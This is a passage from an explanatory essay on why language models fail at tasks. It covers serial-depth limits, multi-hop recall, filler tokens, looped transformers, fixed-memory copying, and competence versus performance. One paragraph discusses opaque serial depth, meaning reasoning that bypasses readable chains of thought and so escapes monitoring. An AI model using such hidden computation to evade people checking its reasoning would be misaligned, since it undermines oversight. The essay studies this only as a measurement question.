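By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, apparently because it leaves out the rounding.) Small open models commonly have about 32 layers and larger ones about 80, so depth would rarely limit a real model on this type of task. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that 2 · ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers are enough to determine whether a path connects two points in a network of n points. With 32 layers, that allows 128 points, compared with 64 symbols in the first task, but the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, or about two million.

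A transformer that can solve a task may exist in theory but be impossible to train. For example, transformers can express parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones) but learn it badly. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained transformers from scratch on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects. They used only the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps, which are as hard to combine as all 120. After each rearrangement, the network had to give the combined effect of all those so far. The researchers recorded the greatest length n at which the best of several training runs was still at least 95% accurate.

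For networks with 6 to 24 layers, the number of layers d needed was close to

d = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8

so about five extra layers doubled the length a network could handle. The formula gives a length of about 23 for 6 layers and 310 for 24 layers. They also trained networks with 6 layers and different widths w, where the width is the length of the list of numbers at each position. These fitted

n = 7.2 · log₂ w − 41.7

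which means that doubling the width added only about seven items. A 6-layer network of width 1,024 would manage about 30.

Simon's argument depends on this kind of evidence, in which the task stays the same and gets harder only as the number of rearrangements grows. Extra depth moves the breaking point much further than extra width, as the theory predicts, so a general shortage of capacity is a poor explanation for the failures. The networks also did far better than the construction guarantees, since by its formula 24 layers are enough for only 16 items. The formula gives a sufficient number of layers, and training found a solution that uses fewer.

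### Two facts in one pass

Language models have to retrieve facts as well as combine them. "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" requires the model to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. If it must answer without writing anything first, it has to do both steps in one forward pass.

In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Eden Biran and colleagues found that models answering questions like this often work out the intermediate answer in the lower layers, at the position where the first part of the question ends, but start on the second step only in later layers. By then, the layers that store the second fact may already have run. To test this, they copied a representation from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the network continue. In many cases where the model had been wrong, this produced the right answer. They counted a case as repaired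 if any of the many layer pairs they tried worked, which somewhat inflates the result. Still, it suggests that in these cases the models had the facts but not enough suitable layers left to use them.

Dozens of layers should be enough to look up two facts in sequence, but the order of the layers that hold the facts also matters. If the model finds the intermediate answer at layer 20 and only layer 15 can look up the next fact, adding layers above 20 doesn't help. Writing the intermediate answer down solves this problem because the new token goes through layer 15 again.

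In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) controlled what the models knew by training them on invented facts. Without written steps, the models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with an ordinary one. The number of layers was the same in both cases, so it can't alone explain the difference. Perhaps the extra training doesn't store new facts in the right layers, whereas pretraining has had many chances to store familiar ones where they are useful.

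A correct answer can also be misleading, because the model may have skipped the intermediate steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" without knowing either the year or the host, because her name and that country often appear together in text. They therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

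### Newer models with written steps switched off

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones do better. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported results on a new set of linked questions about real facts. Without a chain of thought, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%, which was better than the newer Opus 4.5.

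Greenblatt had also measured how well models solve fairly easy mathematics problems when they must answer immediately. The Redwood Research post on these tests reports that Opus 4.5 solved half of the problems that would take a person about 3.5 minutes, and that the length of problem models could solve half the time had been doubling roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the trend is more useful than the exact number of minutes.

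*Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought* (September 2026) tries to measure serial depth directly. Its tests count a step as required only if changing the running value after that step affects the final answer. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, had an estimated depth of 7.2 arithmetic steps, the length at which it was right half the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 came next with 4.1. When the steps were linked facts, Astra managed 3.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 2.8.

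Astra solved one problem that none of the next 35 models did. The problem starts with 12 and applies six rules in order. The first rule is to subtract 9 if the number is bigger than 10 and double it otherwise, and the others are similar. The results after each rule are 3, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 10.

The author says that the project relied heavily on language models and that the exact figures depend somewhat on analysis choices. The depth estimates typically miss the measured breaking points by about 10%, but by around 30% in Astra's worst cases. Astra was also tested at a low reasoning setting, with checks on its token use, because it has no official way to switch reasoning off.

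Even if these estimates are somewhat wrong, they are far below what the theory allows. The values in the six-rule problem always stay between 1 and 20, so each rule is a small table from twenty numbers to twenty numbers. A model can combine six such tables in pairs in three rounds, and the 2025 formula needs only 17 layers for this if each rule comes as a single symbol. A model that fails on this problem hasn't reached the limit set by TC⁰. It probably hasn't learned to use its layers this way, because it has to use the same layers for everything else and can normally write its steps down.

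### Do meaningless tokens help?

To test whether the content of a model's tokens matters, or only the extra pass that comes with each one, researchers put filler before the answer, such as a row of dots or "1 2 3". Each filler token gives the network another position where it can compute. But the tokens are the same whatever the network has worked out, so they can't carry a result from the upper layers back to the lower ones. Filler therefore adds parallel computation without increasing the number of steps the network can compute in sequence.

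Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even when the number of filler tokens grows polynomially with the input length. Filler can therefore help with problems that split into parallel parts, but it can't remove the limit on serial computation. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) found some parallel tasks on which filler worked as well as a real chain of thought. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on standard questions.

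That has changed with newer models. In a test that Redwood Research published in December 2025, filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition problems from 45% to 51%, and repeating the problem several times had a similar effect. The difference is too large to be chance, so part of what limits these models when they answer at once is a lack of room for parallel work. Writing out steps adds this room as well as serial depth, so researchers should compare it with filler, not with answering at once, to measure how much serial depth contributes.

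In tests, Astra could handle about 4.2 steps when a short program repeated them in a loop, and 5.5 when the program listed each repetition separately. The calculation is equally deep in both cases, but the longer program gives each step its own tokens.

### Running the same layers again

Another way to add depth is to pass the representations through the same layers several times before the model writes a token, as looped or recurrent-depth transformers do. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes two small open examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. Looping saves memory because the model stores only one set of weights, but it takes about as much computation as a model with 44 or 192 separate layers would.

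Running the layers a second time also addresses the problem that Biran and colleagues found. In Nanbeige, an intermediate answer that first appears in layer 20 can then reach layer 15, where the next fact may be stored.

A fixed number of loops doesn't take a model out of TC⁰, because its depth is still constant. To get beyond TC⁰, the number of loops has to grow with the length of the input, though it can grow very slowly. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a block of eight layers, repeated ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and followed by nine more layers, can recognise any regular language. A thousand swaps would take 8 · 10 + 9 = 89 layers of computation, and the same weights would work for any length. Each round needs eight layers, compared with four in their other formula, partly because a repeated layer can't have its round number built in and has to compute which positions should take part.

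According to news reports, GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. The write-up of the September tests calls looping the likely reason for its lead, since its advantage is largest on problems with many serial or parallel steps and it isn't unusually good at recalling obscure facts. We would expect both if a model gained depth without gaining weights to store facts in. Tests on small open models with different numbers of loops were too noisy to settle the question. OpenAI's chief scientist has said only that the depth of its present frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka notes that twice as many ordinary layers would also fit that statement.

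The amount a model can compute before it writes matters to people who read chains of thought to check what it is doing. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through readable text. In open models, this length mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. It could grow much faster in designs that feed the network's internal numbers back into it instead of a written token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the same point about these designs, where unwritten reasoning can continue for as many steps as the model has tokens.

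### Recurrent networks and the cost of parallelism

Older recurrent networks can in principle track the cups, because the internal state they carry from token to token could hold the current order. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the longest chain of sequential steps grows with the number of layers L in a transformer, apart from logarithmic terms, and with L + T in a recurrent network, where T is the number of tokens. A 24-layer recurrent network that reads a thousand swaps can therefore take about a thousand sequential steps without writing anything down.

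William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal tested this in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024). A single-layer recurrent network learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, while transformers and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. Mamba is a newer design that also carries a state from token to token, but its updates are simple enough for a computer to combine in parallel, much as the four people combined swaps. The researchers proved that it too stays within TC⁰, so having a state isn't enough if the network can only update it in ways that allow this shortcut.

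The same property makes transformers and Mamba practical to train. They can process all the positions of a training text at once, while an ordinary recurrent network has to process them one at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, though they call this speculative. If they are right, the limit on serial depth comes more from the decision to train quickly on very large amounts of text than from attention.

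## Which of these failures does the training task fail to predict?

The limit on serial computation depends on the number of layers, which nobody could work out from the training text. The other three failures are harder to attribute, because both the network and its training could have contributed to them. Researchers can separate their effects by changing one and keeping the other the same.

### Three tests

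Researchers can keep the architecture and change the task by using different text, a different objective or a different way of presenting the input. If the failure disappears, the architecture allows success, so the original task was at least part of the cause, though perhaps not all of it, because another network might have succeeded at the same task. New training can also hide a weakness without removing it, for example by teaching a model to write down its steps.

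Researchers can also keep the task and change the architecture. If one network fails and another succeeds, the task alone can't predict the failure. If both fail, the task is a more likely cause, but the networks may also share an internal constraint, since even very different designs usually learn by gradient descent and have similar sizes. When the results differ, researchers can easily blame the wrong part of the network, because two architectures rarely differ in only one respect.

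Finally, researchers can examine the network before training, when any bias it has can't have come from the text. This test can't identify failures, because an untrained network fails at every task, and training may later remove or strengthen the biases it finds. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that untrained transformers strongly prefer certain tokens, and that the preferred tokens depend on the random starting weights. We should therefore see the same bias from several random starts before we attribute it to the architecture.

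### Copying with a fixed memory

Copying a passage from the prompt is a good case for these tests because architectures differ greatly in how they store text. A transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. A state-space model such as Mamba compresses all earlier tokens into a fixed-size set of numbers, called its state.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a fixed state limits copying. Once the model has read the text, its output depends only on the state. A state of b bits has 2ᵇ possible settings, so the model can correctly copy at most 2ᵇ different texts. If a text consists of L tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of D, then

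share of texts copied correctly ≤ 2ᵇ / Dᴸ

There are about 2¹⁴¹⁰ possible strings of 300 letters, so a model with a 1,400-bit state could copy only about one in a thousand of them, however it was trained. A small transformer can copy much longer strings by searching the original for the last few tokens it wrote and writing the token that follows them.

Jelassi and colleagues then compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers, and found a difference that the training task can't explain. The models had been trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, and Mamba was slightly better at predicting that text. But when the models had to find a number in a phone book with at least 70 entries, the smallest Pythia model, with 410 million weights, beat the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion.

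Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has room for about 2,000 tokens, and they note that the larger Mamba models had enough bits to store the texts they failed to copy. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that Mamba ran out of memory.

*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) found another cause. The researchers gave two Mamba models the name to look up before the phone book, so the models only had to remember one number. Accuracy still fell as the phone book got longer. Writing the word "target" before the correct entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books. Without this hint, the network needed nearly ten layers to represent clearly that an entry was the relevant one, and several more before this affected the gates that control what goes into the state. By then, many of the layers that should have stored the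 number had already run. When the researchers increased the gate values for the ten digits of the correct number, accuracy became almost perfect.

In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained several language models on the same text, changing mainly the attention mechanism, and tested how well each model predicted the next token of a passage it had just read. With passages of 2,048 tokens, an ordinary transformer was right 95.4% of the time, while DeltaNet, which has a fixed-size state, was right 56% of the time. DeltaNet would have scored around 50% without reading the passage first, so it made little use of its memory of the passage.

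After extra training on copying, DeltaNet scored 99.8% on passages of 4,096 tokens. Its state was no larger than before, so lack of space can't have caused the earlier failure at these lengths. The extra training also reduced accuracy on text that the model had not read before, from 49.4% to 22.4%. A milder method improved recall with much less damage. It repeated some sentences in the ordinary training text and gave more weight to predictions that depend on distant context.

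DeltaNet's failure to copy therefore depends on both the training task and the architecture. The transformer learned to copy from ordinary text alone, while DeltaNet could learn to copy but needed more practice. A researcher who varied only the training or only the architecture would have attributed the failure to that factor alone.

Developers now often combine fixed-memory layers with ordinary attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) lists several released models, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, that use many fixed-memory layers and a few attention layers. In the controlled comparisons of *Retrievit* (2026), such hybrids retrieved information better than pure state-space models, but transformers were still best at linking two pieces of information.

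### Different architectures, similar learning

The best evidence for the task-level account comes from ordinary prediction. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model (a modern recurrent network) with the same tokenizer on the same text in the same order. They repeated this from six random starts and saved each model 73 times during training. They also studied existing transformers with up to 12 billion weights.

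They compared the models' predictions with those of n-grams, which estimate the probability of a word by counting how often it follows the previous n − 1 words. All the architectures went through the same phases. At first, their predictions mostly followed how common each word was. Then they became more like predictions based on the previous word, then the previous two, and eventually the previous four. From training step 80 onwards, the correlation between the three architectures' word probabilities was at least 0.93.

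A formula using only a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context explained up to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions. This share peaked early but stayed above half, even for the largest models. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting text may be the decisive influence on these phases. Their reading is reasonable, but the Mamba and RWKV models were small, with under 170 million weights each, and had fairly little training.

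These results and the large differences in copying come from measuring different things. Michaelov and colleagues tested words in single sentences, where a model rarely needs to remember a distant passage. Lindqvist and Orvieto's measurements on ordinary text show how both results can be true. For about 98% of tokens, the fixed-memory models typically gave the correct token a probability within 4% of the transformer's. For the other 1.7%, which completed a rare pair of tokens that had already occurred in the text, the probability was 11–20% lower than the transformer's. An average over all tokens would barely show that difference.

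Simon's argument leads us to expect this pattern, since only the rare pairs put a heavy load on memory.

### Position and swaps

Researchers have made similar comparisons for two of the four failures. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten documents, one of which contained the answer, on a Pythia transformer and two Mamba models trained on the same text. The table shows how much more accurate each model was when the answer was at the start or end than when it was in the middle.

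| Model | Start minus middle | End minus middle |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | +5.2 points | +7.5 points |
| Mamba | −0.1 points | +7.7 points |
| Mamba-2 | −1.8 points | +10.5 points |

All three did better with information at the end, but only the transformer did better with information at the start. Behera and colleagues call their results exploratory, and the start advantage depended on the prompt. Putting the question both before and after the documents gave a state-space model a start advantage of 10.3 points, and a different prompt almost removed the transformer's. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) also reports a start advantage in other state-space models, so causal attention isn't the only possible cause.

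Training changes positional bias too. Wu and colleagues trained small networks on data in which the useful item was usually first, in the middle or last, and its placement strongly affected which positions the networks favoured. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed a large model, Hunyuan-A13B, through extra training on long texts and found that its weakness in the middle became much smaller.

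*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer, a recurrent network and a hybrid of the two on short programs. Some programs tested serial computation by repeatedly swapping the values of five variables, much like the five cups. The transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the number of swaps grew, while the recurrent network and the hybrid stayed almost perfect at every length tested. Other programs required looking up one entry in a long list. On these, the transformer and the hybrid did well, but the recurrent network got worse as the list grew.

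One small design choice made most of the difference on the swaps. The recurrent network updates its state by multiplying it by a matrix, which it builds from a list of numbers k. Suppose that the state holds two values, x and y, and that k is (1, −1)/√2. Two possible updates are

I − kkᵀ: (x, y) → ((x + y)/2, (x + y)/2)

I − 2kkᵀ: (x, y) → (y, x)

where I is the matrix that changes nothing. The first update averages the values, so the network can no longer tell which was which, while the second swaps them. Without the factor of 2, the recurrent network got only about 22% right after 64 or 128 swaps, when guessing would give 20%. The training programs were the same, so the training task can't account for this drop.

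This recurrent network can process a training text in parallel about as efficiently as a transformer. That counts against Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier suggestion that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits.

### Verdicts on the four failures

The table shows the test results for each failure. The last two columns give the verdict under a coarse description of the task ("model the distribution of text") and a fine one ("predict the next token, left to right, under this tokenizer").

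| Failure | Same architecture, different task | Same task, different architecture | Before training | Does the coarse description predict it? | Does the fine description predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization errors | Regrouping digits removes about half the errors in long sums | No clean comparison | Uninformative | No | Yes for sums and glitch tokens, partly for spelling |
| Reversal curse | Hidden names or reversed text remove much of it | Position scheme matters in small diffusion models | Uninformative | No | Yes for its direction, no for its severity |
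| Positional bias | Changes with what training requires | End advantage shared, start advantage varies | First and last tokens already have the most influence | Yes for the end, no for the start | Yes for the end, no for the start |
| Limit on serial steps | Written steps get around it | Some recurrent networks avoid it on swaps | Layers can be counted | No | No |

The fine description does better in the first two rows partly because it already specifies the tokenizer and the reading order. Its predictions about tokenization are still informative, because someone with the tokenizer and the training text, but no network, could work out which sums have misaligned digits and which tokens almost never occur. They could not work out how accurately a network learns the spelling of its tokens, so the verdict on spelling is weaker.

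The reversal curse is a less convincing success for the fine description. The left-to-right order gives a model no practice at the reverse prediction, but to predict a failure we also have to assume that the network won't learn the reverse fact without practice. This assumption about the network isn't part of the task, and Wang and Sun's models show that it isn't always true. A useful test would be to train a recurrent network from left to right on the same invented facts. If it also failed, attention would be a less likely cause.

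For positional bias, we can predict the advantage for recent text from the statistics of language, because the next word usually depends most on nearby words. But neither description predicts the advantage for text at the start without some information about the network or the prompt. It isn't enough that titles and opening sentences often introduce the subject. Early tokens have more influence even in an untrained transformer, and the two Mamba models trained on the same text as Pythia had no start advantage.

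Neither description limits serial depth. Text contains calculations of many lengths, and a perfect predictor would finish all of them. From the coarse description, we can predict that models will do worse on rare calculations than on common ones, as McCoy and colleagues found with ciphers, but not that a transformer will need about five more layers each time the number of rearrangements doubles. In the swap experiment, the transformer and the recurrent network had the same task under either description, but only the transformer failed.

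### Who predicted the failures in advance?

These verdicts are about what someone could have predicted. What researchers actually predicted before they saw the failures is a separate matter.

Serial depth has the best record of prediction. Merrill and Sabharwal published their theorem in 2022, and experiments on rearranging five objects followed in 2024. The theorem gave a reason to expect a particular pattern of failure, in which depth matters more than size and writing down steps helps. It did not predict failure itself, because people already knew that language models made mistakes in long calculations. Its premises were a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, both of which belong to the inner environment.

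The limit on copying was also derived from a premise about the network's internals, the size of its state. Jelassi and colleagues published their proof and experiments together, so we can't tell how much earlier observations shaped the proof. Lindqvist and Orvieto provide a clearer case. They found that the state of a small network could hold about one association for every 36 numbers in it. From this they predicted that a single layer of the size used in their language models could retrieve about 3,600 associations. They then trained two such layers on 4,096 associations, and the layers retrieved 3,442 and 3,018, or 4% and 16% fewer than predicted.

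The main explanations of the reversal curse came after Berglund and colleagues reported it in 2023, so they didn't predict it. The first proof about its cause in a one-layer model followed in 2024, and Ma and colleagues explained why "A is A" statements help in 2026. These explanations have since led to successful predictions about remedies, which is some evidence for them.

The theories of positional bias also came after the failure had been observed. Liu and colleagues described the dip in the middle in 2023. Wu and colleagues' 2025 theory explained only the advantage at the start and left the rest as an open problem. Chowdhury and Herasimchyk and colleagues already knew the shape they had to explain when they added residual connections in 2026.

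Rumbelow and Watkins discovered glitch tokens, a tokenization failure, before anyone had explained them. Land and Bartolo later predicted which tokens would fail in other models, but they used the networks' embeddings rather than the training task. They could have made a similar prediction by comparing the tokenizer's vocabulary with the training text, if developers had published both.

In this record, task-level accounts therefore didn't predict any of the four failures in advance. Their best predictions are about how probability affects performance on ciphers and counting. But architectural accounts also failed to predict the reversal curse and the dip in the middle, so the record clearly supports them only for serial depth and copying.

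### A defence of task-level accounts

A defender of task-level accounts could reply that most of these failures happen well before the architecture reaches its limit. DeltaNet had enough memory to copy 4,096 tokens but didn't learn to do so from ordinary text, in which only 1.7% of tokens directly rewarded this type of recall. Language models fail at six-step calculations that their layers could in theory handle, probably because they can normally write the steps down. In both cases, training did little to develop the ability. On this view, we should predict a model's failures from what its training rarely rewards, and theorems about what the architecture can never do are of little practical use.

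The defender could add that random strings and shuffled cups are artificial. On ordinary sentences, three very different architectures make similar predictions and learn them in a similar order. A task-level account may also include a simple penalty for distance or for each extra step, as Anderson's method allows.

This reply is probably right about many everyday failures. But a transformer learned to copy from the same text that DeltaNet failed to learn from, so we can't tell how much practice is too little without knowing something about the network. Adding a penalty for each operation to the account has the same problem. A transformer would need a high penalty for each extra swap and a low one for looking up a distant item, while the recurrent network in *Olmo Hybrid* would need the reverse. The theorist would have to get those penalties from the architecture or from the failures themselves.

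## Do competence and performance differ in a language model?

When a language model fails at a task that its architecture could in theory handle, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not show it. Linguists and psychologists make a similar distinction in people between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, which is what someone does under given conditions.

### Chomsky's distinction

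Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in the 1960s to describe knowledge of language. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native speaker who knows how to conjugate "swim" but says "I swimmed yesterday". Most of us get lost in sentences like "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", which uses the same rule as "The mouse that the cat bit died" but requires us to hold more in memory. By contrast, someone who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin because they never learned it lacks the competence.

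Psychologists separate competence from performance by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies may drop their toys because they know nothing about gravity or just because they have poor control of their hands. When they watch puppet shows, they look longer at an object that floats without support, so they do expect objects to fall. The same method can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar.

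Firestone wants researchers to distinguish competence from performance in machines too. Some image classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But a classifier has to pick from a fixed list of labels, and people given a similar list chose the machine's label more often than chance would predict. Other failures are harder to attribute to the test's constraints. Nine networks learned to judge whether two shapes were touching, but stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone takes this to be a deep difference from people.

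### Three ways a failure can mislead

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Researchers readily accept that a model can succeed without competence, for instance by memorising the test, but less often consider that it can fail despite being competent. Millière and Rathkopf describe three ways this can happen.

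**Auxiliary task demands** are things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. In one test of analogical reasoning, the model is shown that ABC becomes ABE and has to say what MNO becomes. Models did well with the normal alphabet but worse with a shuffled one, and some researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version also requires counting places in an unfamiliar alphabet, which models did badly without a programming tool. People have to keep track of places too, but they can look back at the alphabet.

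A comparison can also place different demands on people and language models. In one study, people beat the models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received training and feedback while the models had seen no examples. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

**Computational limits** can hide an ability when a model has to answer after too few processing steps. Millière and Rathkopf's clearest example is Huginn, an experimental model that can loop through the same layers a variable number of times. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars because something was too big. With the same weights and prompt, the model favoured "jars" after a few loops and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

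**Mechanistic interference** occurs when one process in the network disrupts another. Researchers have studied this in small transformers trained on modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, so that 8 + 7 = 3. The network first memorises the training examples and later forms a general method. For a while, the memorised answers still interfere with the method on new problems, so the network does worse on them than it would using the method alone.

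This kind of defence is easy to overuse. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) compares the miscounted r's in "strawberry" to a limit of perception, because the model doesn't receive individual letters. But Llama still made most of its counting errors when Zheng and colleagues showed it the letters separately, so not receiving individual letters may not be the whole explanation.

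### Probabilities and prompted answers

We can sometimes remove a task demand by reading a language model's probabilities instead of asking it a question. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) did this with three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and three Flan-T5 models, all now old. To test grammar, for example, they could compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or they could quote those words and ask the model which word was most likely to come next. A model that reported its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways.

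Across tests of word prediction, plausibility and grammar, a model's direct probabilities often differed from its answers to prompts and generally gave similar or better results. The two also tended to agree less as the question moved further from simple next-word prediction. A wrong answer to "Is this a good sentence of English?" is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned the grammar.

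Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank similarly argued in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) that judging a sentence explicitly requires more than sensitivity to grammar. If this extra demand hurts small models most, a prompted test can overstate larger models' advantage in grammar, because part of their higher score comes from being better at taking the test.

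Probabilities are the network's output, so Hu and Levy compared two kinds of behaviour, one of which was closer to what the model had trained on. Their experiments therefore don't quite show a hidden competence behind the performance. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which many developers don't provide. Two days before the paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped letting users of one of its models get the probability of any token they chose.

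### Looking for competence inside the network

Other researchers look for competence in a network's internal representations. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024), He, Nie and colleagues gave small Llama and Qwen models pairs of sentences such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". They trained a probe to tell good sentences from bad ones using the model's representation of the last token. The probe scored 97% on syntax, while the models scored 56.1% when asked which sentence was better, where guessing would give about 50%.

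A probe can also succeed by finding accidental patterns in the test sentences. To control for this, He and colleagues trained another probe on random numbers assigned to each sentence, and adjusted the score:

corrected score = real score × (1 + (0.5 − random score) / 0.5)

If the random probe scores 0.5, the real score doesn't change. If it scores 0.6, a real score of 0.97 falls to about 0.78.

The 41-point gap exaggerates the difference between what the models encode and what they can output when prompted, because the probe learned from labelled examples of the task and the prompted models had none. Instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, improved the prompted answers about grammar but hardly changed the probe's scores. We would expect this if the tuning mainly helped the models use information they already had.

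van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, warn that a powerful probe may learn the task itself, and that a network may never use the information a probe finds. The network in Ait Hou and colleagues' study, for example, encoded the number of items in a list even when it gave the wrong number. That is evidence of information about the count, but a capacity to count also requires some way to turn it into an answer.

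Changing the network's internal numbers and watching the output is a better test. van Duijn and colleagues describe a small transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover the pieces' positions from its internal numbers. When researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, so it was using the information. Experiments like this require access to the weights, which limits most of them to small models and narrow tasks.

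### What should we idealise away?

In *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Millière points out a difference between human and machine errors. We can attribute many human failures to temporary conditions, then remove those conditions and see what the person can do. A tired speaker who says "swimmed" will say "swam" after a rest. A network with fixed weights doesn't get tired, and the same prompt always gives it the same probabilities. If we dismiss its permanent failures as performance errors, we may credit it with almost any ability.

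This objection is a good one, but it would also rule out a standard example of the distinction in people. Human working memory is limited even after rest, yet linguists don't conclude that people lack the grammar for long nested sentences. They discount the failure because a reader with a pencil can work such a sentence out using rules they already know. So the limit doesn't have to be temporary, but we must be able to relax it without changing what the person knows or giving them the answer.

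A random choice of tokens is probably the closest thing to a slip of the tongue in a language model. The same model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Many errors remain, however, when a developer turns this randomness off by always taking the most probable token.

Written steps are a fairly clear case of competence and performance differing. A model might track five cups correctly when it can write down their order after each move, but fail when it has to answer at once. Because the weights are the same in both cases, the failure doesn't show that the model can't track cups, though it still lacks the narrower competence to track them in a single forward pass. Success with a prompt that supplied the method for each step would be weaker evidence of the model's competence, because some of the ability would come from whoever wrote the prompt.

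We also have to decide whether we mean the network alone or the network with its notes. van Duijn and colleagues compare including the notes to the philosophical view that a notebook can be part of a person's thinking if they rely on it consistently. Either choice is fine as long as we state it.

Depth is different because we can't add layers to an ordinary transformer without changing the rest. A deeper transformer needs new weights, so it is a different network and may have learned something else. When an ordinary transformer answers at once, its depth therefore belongs to its competence. In Huginn, however, a user can increase the effective depth by running the same layers again, so depth belongs to performance.

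A limit on context length can be a limit on performance or on competence. If an operator cuts off a document to save money, the missing text limits performance. If the model was never trained on positions that far into a text, removing the operator's limit may reveal no further competence, because the model may not have learned to use them. A model that finds a fact at the end of a prompt but misses it in the middle has some competence to answer the question, but that competence depends on where the fact appears.

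The reversal curse is mostly a failure of competence by the same test. GPT-3 could reverse a fact stated in its prompt, but such a prompt supplies the knowledge the model lacked.

Millière suggests that networks with competing circuits offer a closer parallel to Chomsky's distinction. If disabling one circuit lets a correct method take over, researchers have independent evidence that the network already had the competence. Without such evidence, the claim that a model could do something under ideal conditions is very hard to refute.

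### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A widely discussed dispute from 2025 turned on the same distinction. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles that they could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, you move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one:

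moves for n discs = 2ⁿ − 1

Ten discs take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767.

The models usually got the early moves right, but their accuracy fell sharply beyond about eight discs. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they broke the rules, repeated positions and, surprisingly, wrote fewer tokens as the puzzles became too hard for them to solve. The Apple researchers took this as evidence of a deeper limit on reasoning.

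One reply was that the models had too much to write. If each move takes ten tokens, a solution for fifteen discs takes about 330,000, more than the models of the time could write in one answer. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several of them, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen discs. In preliminary tests, they wrote it very accurately in fewer than 5,000 tokens.

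That result shows that the models could state the method, but not that they could carry it out. The models may also have remembered the program, because it is a standard exercise for students. Output length is a poor explanation for failures at nine discs, since the 511 moves in the final answer would take only about 5,000 tokens. The models may have used more tokens by writing the moves several times while reasoning.

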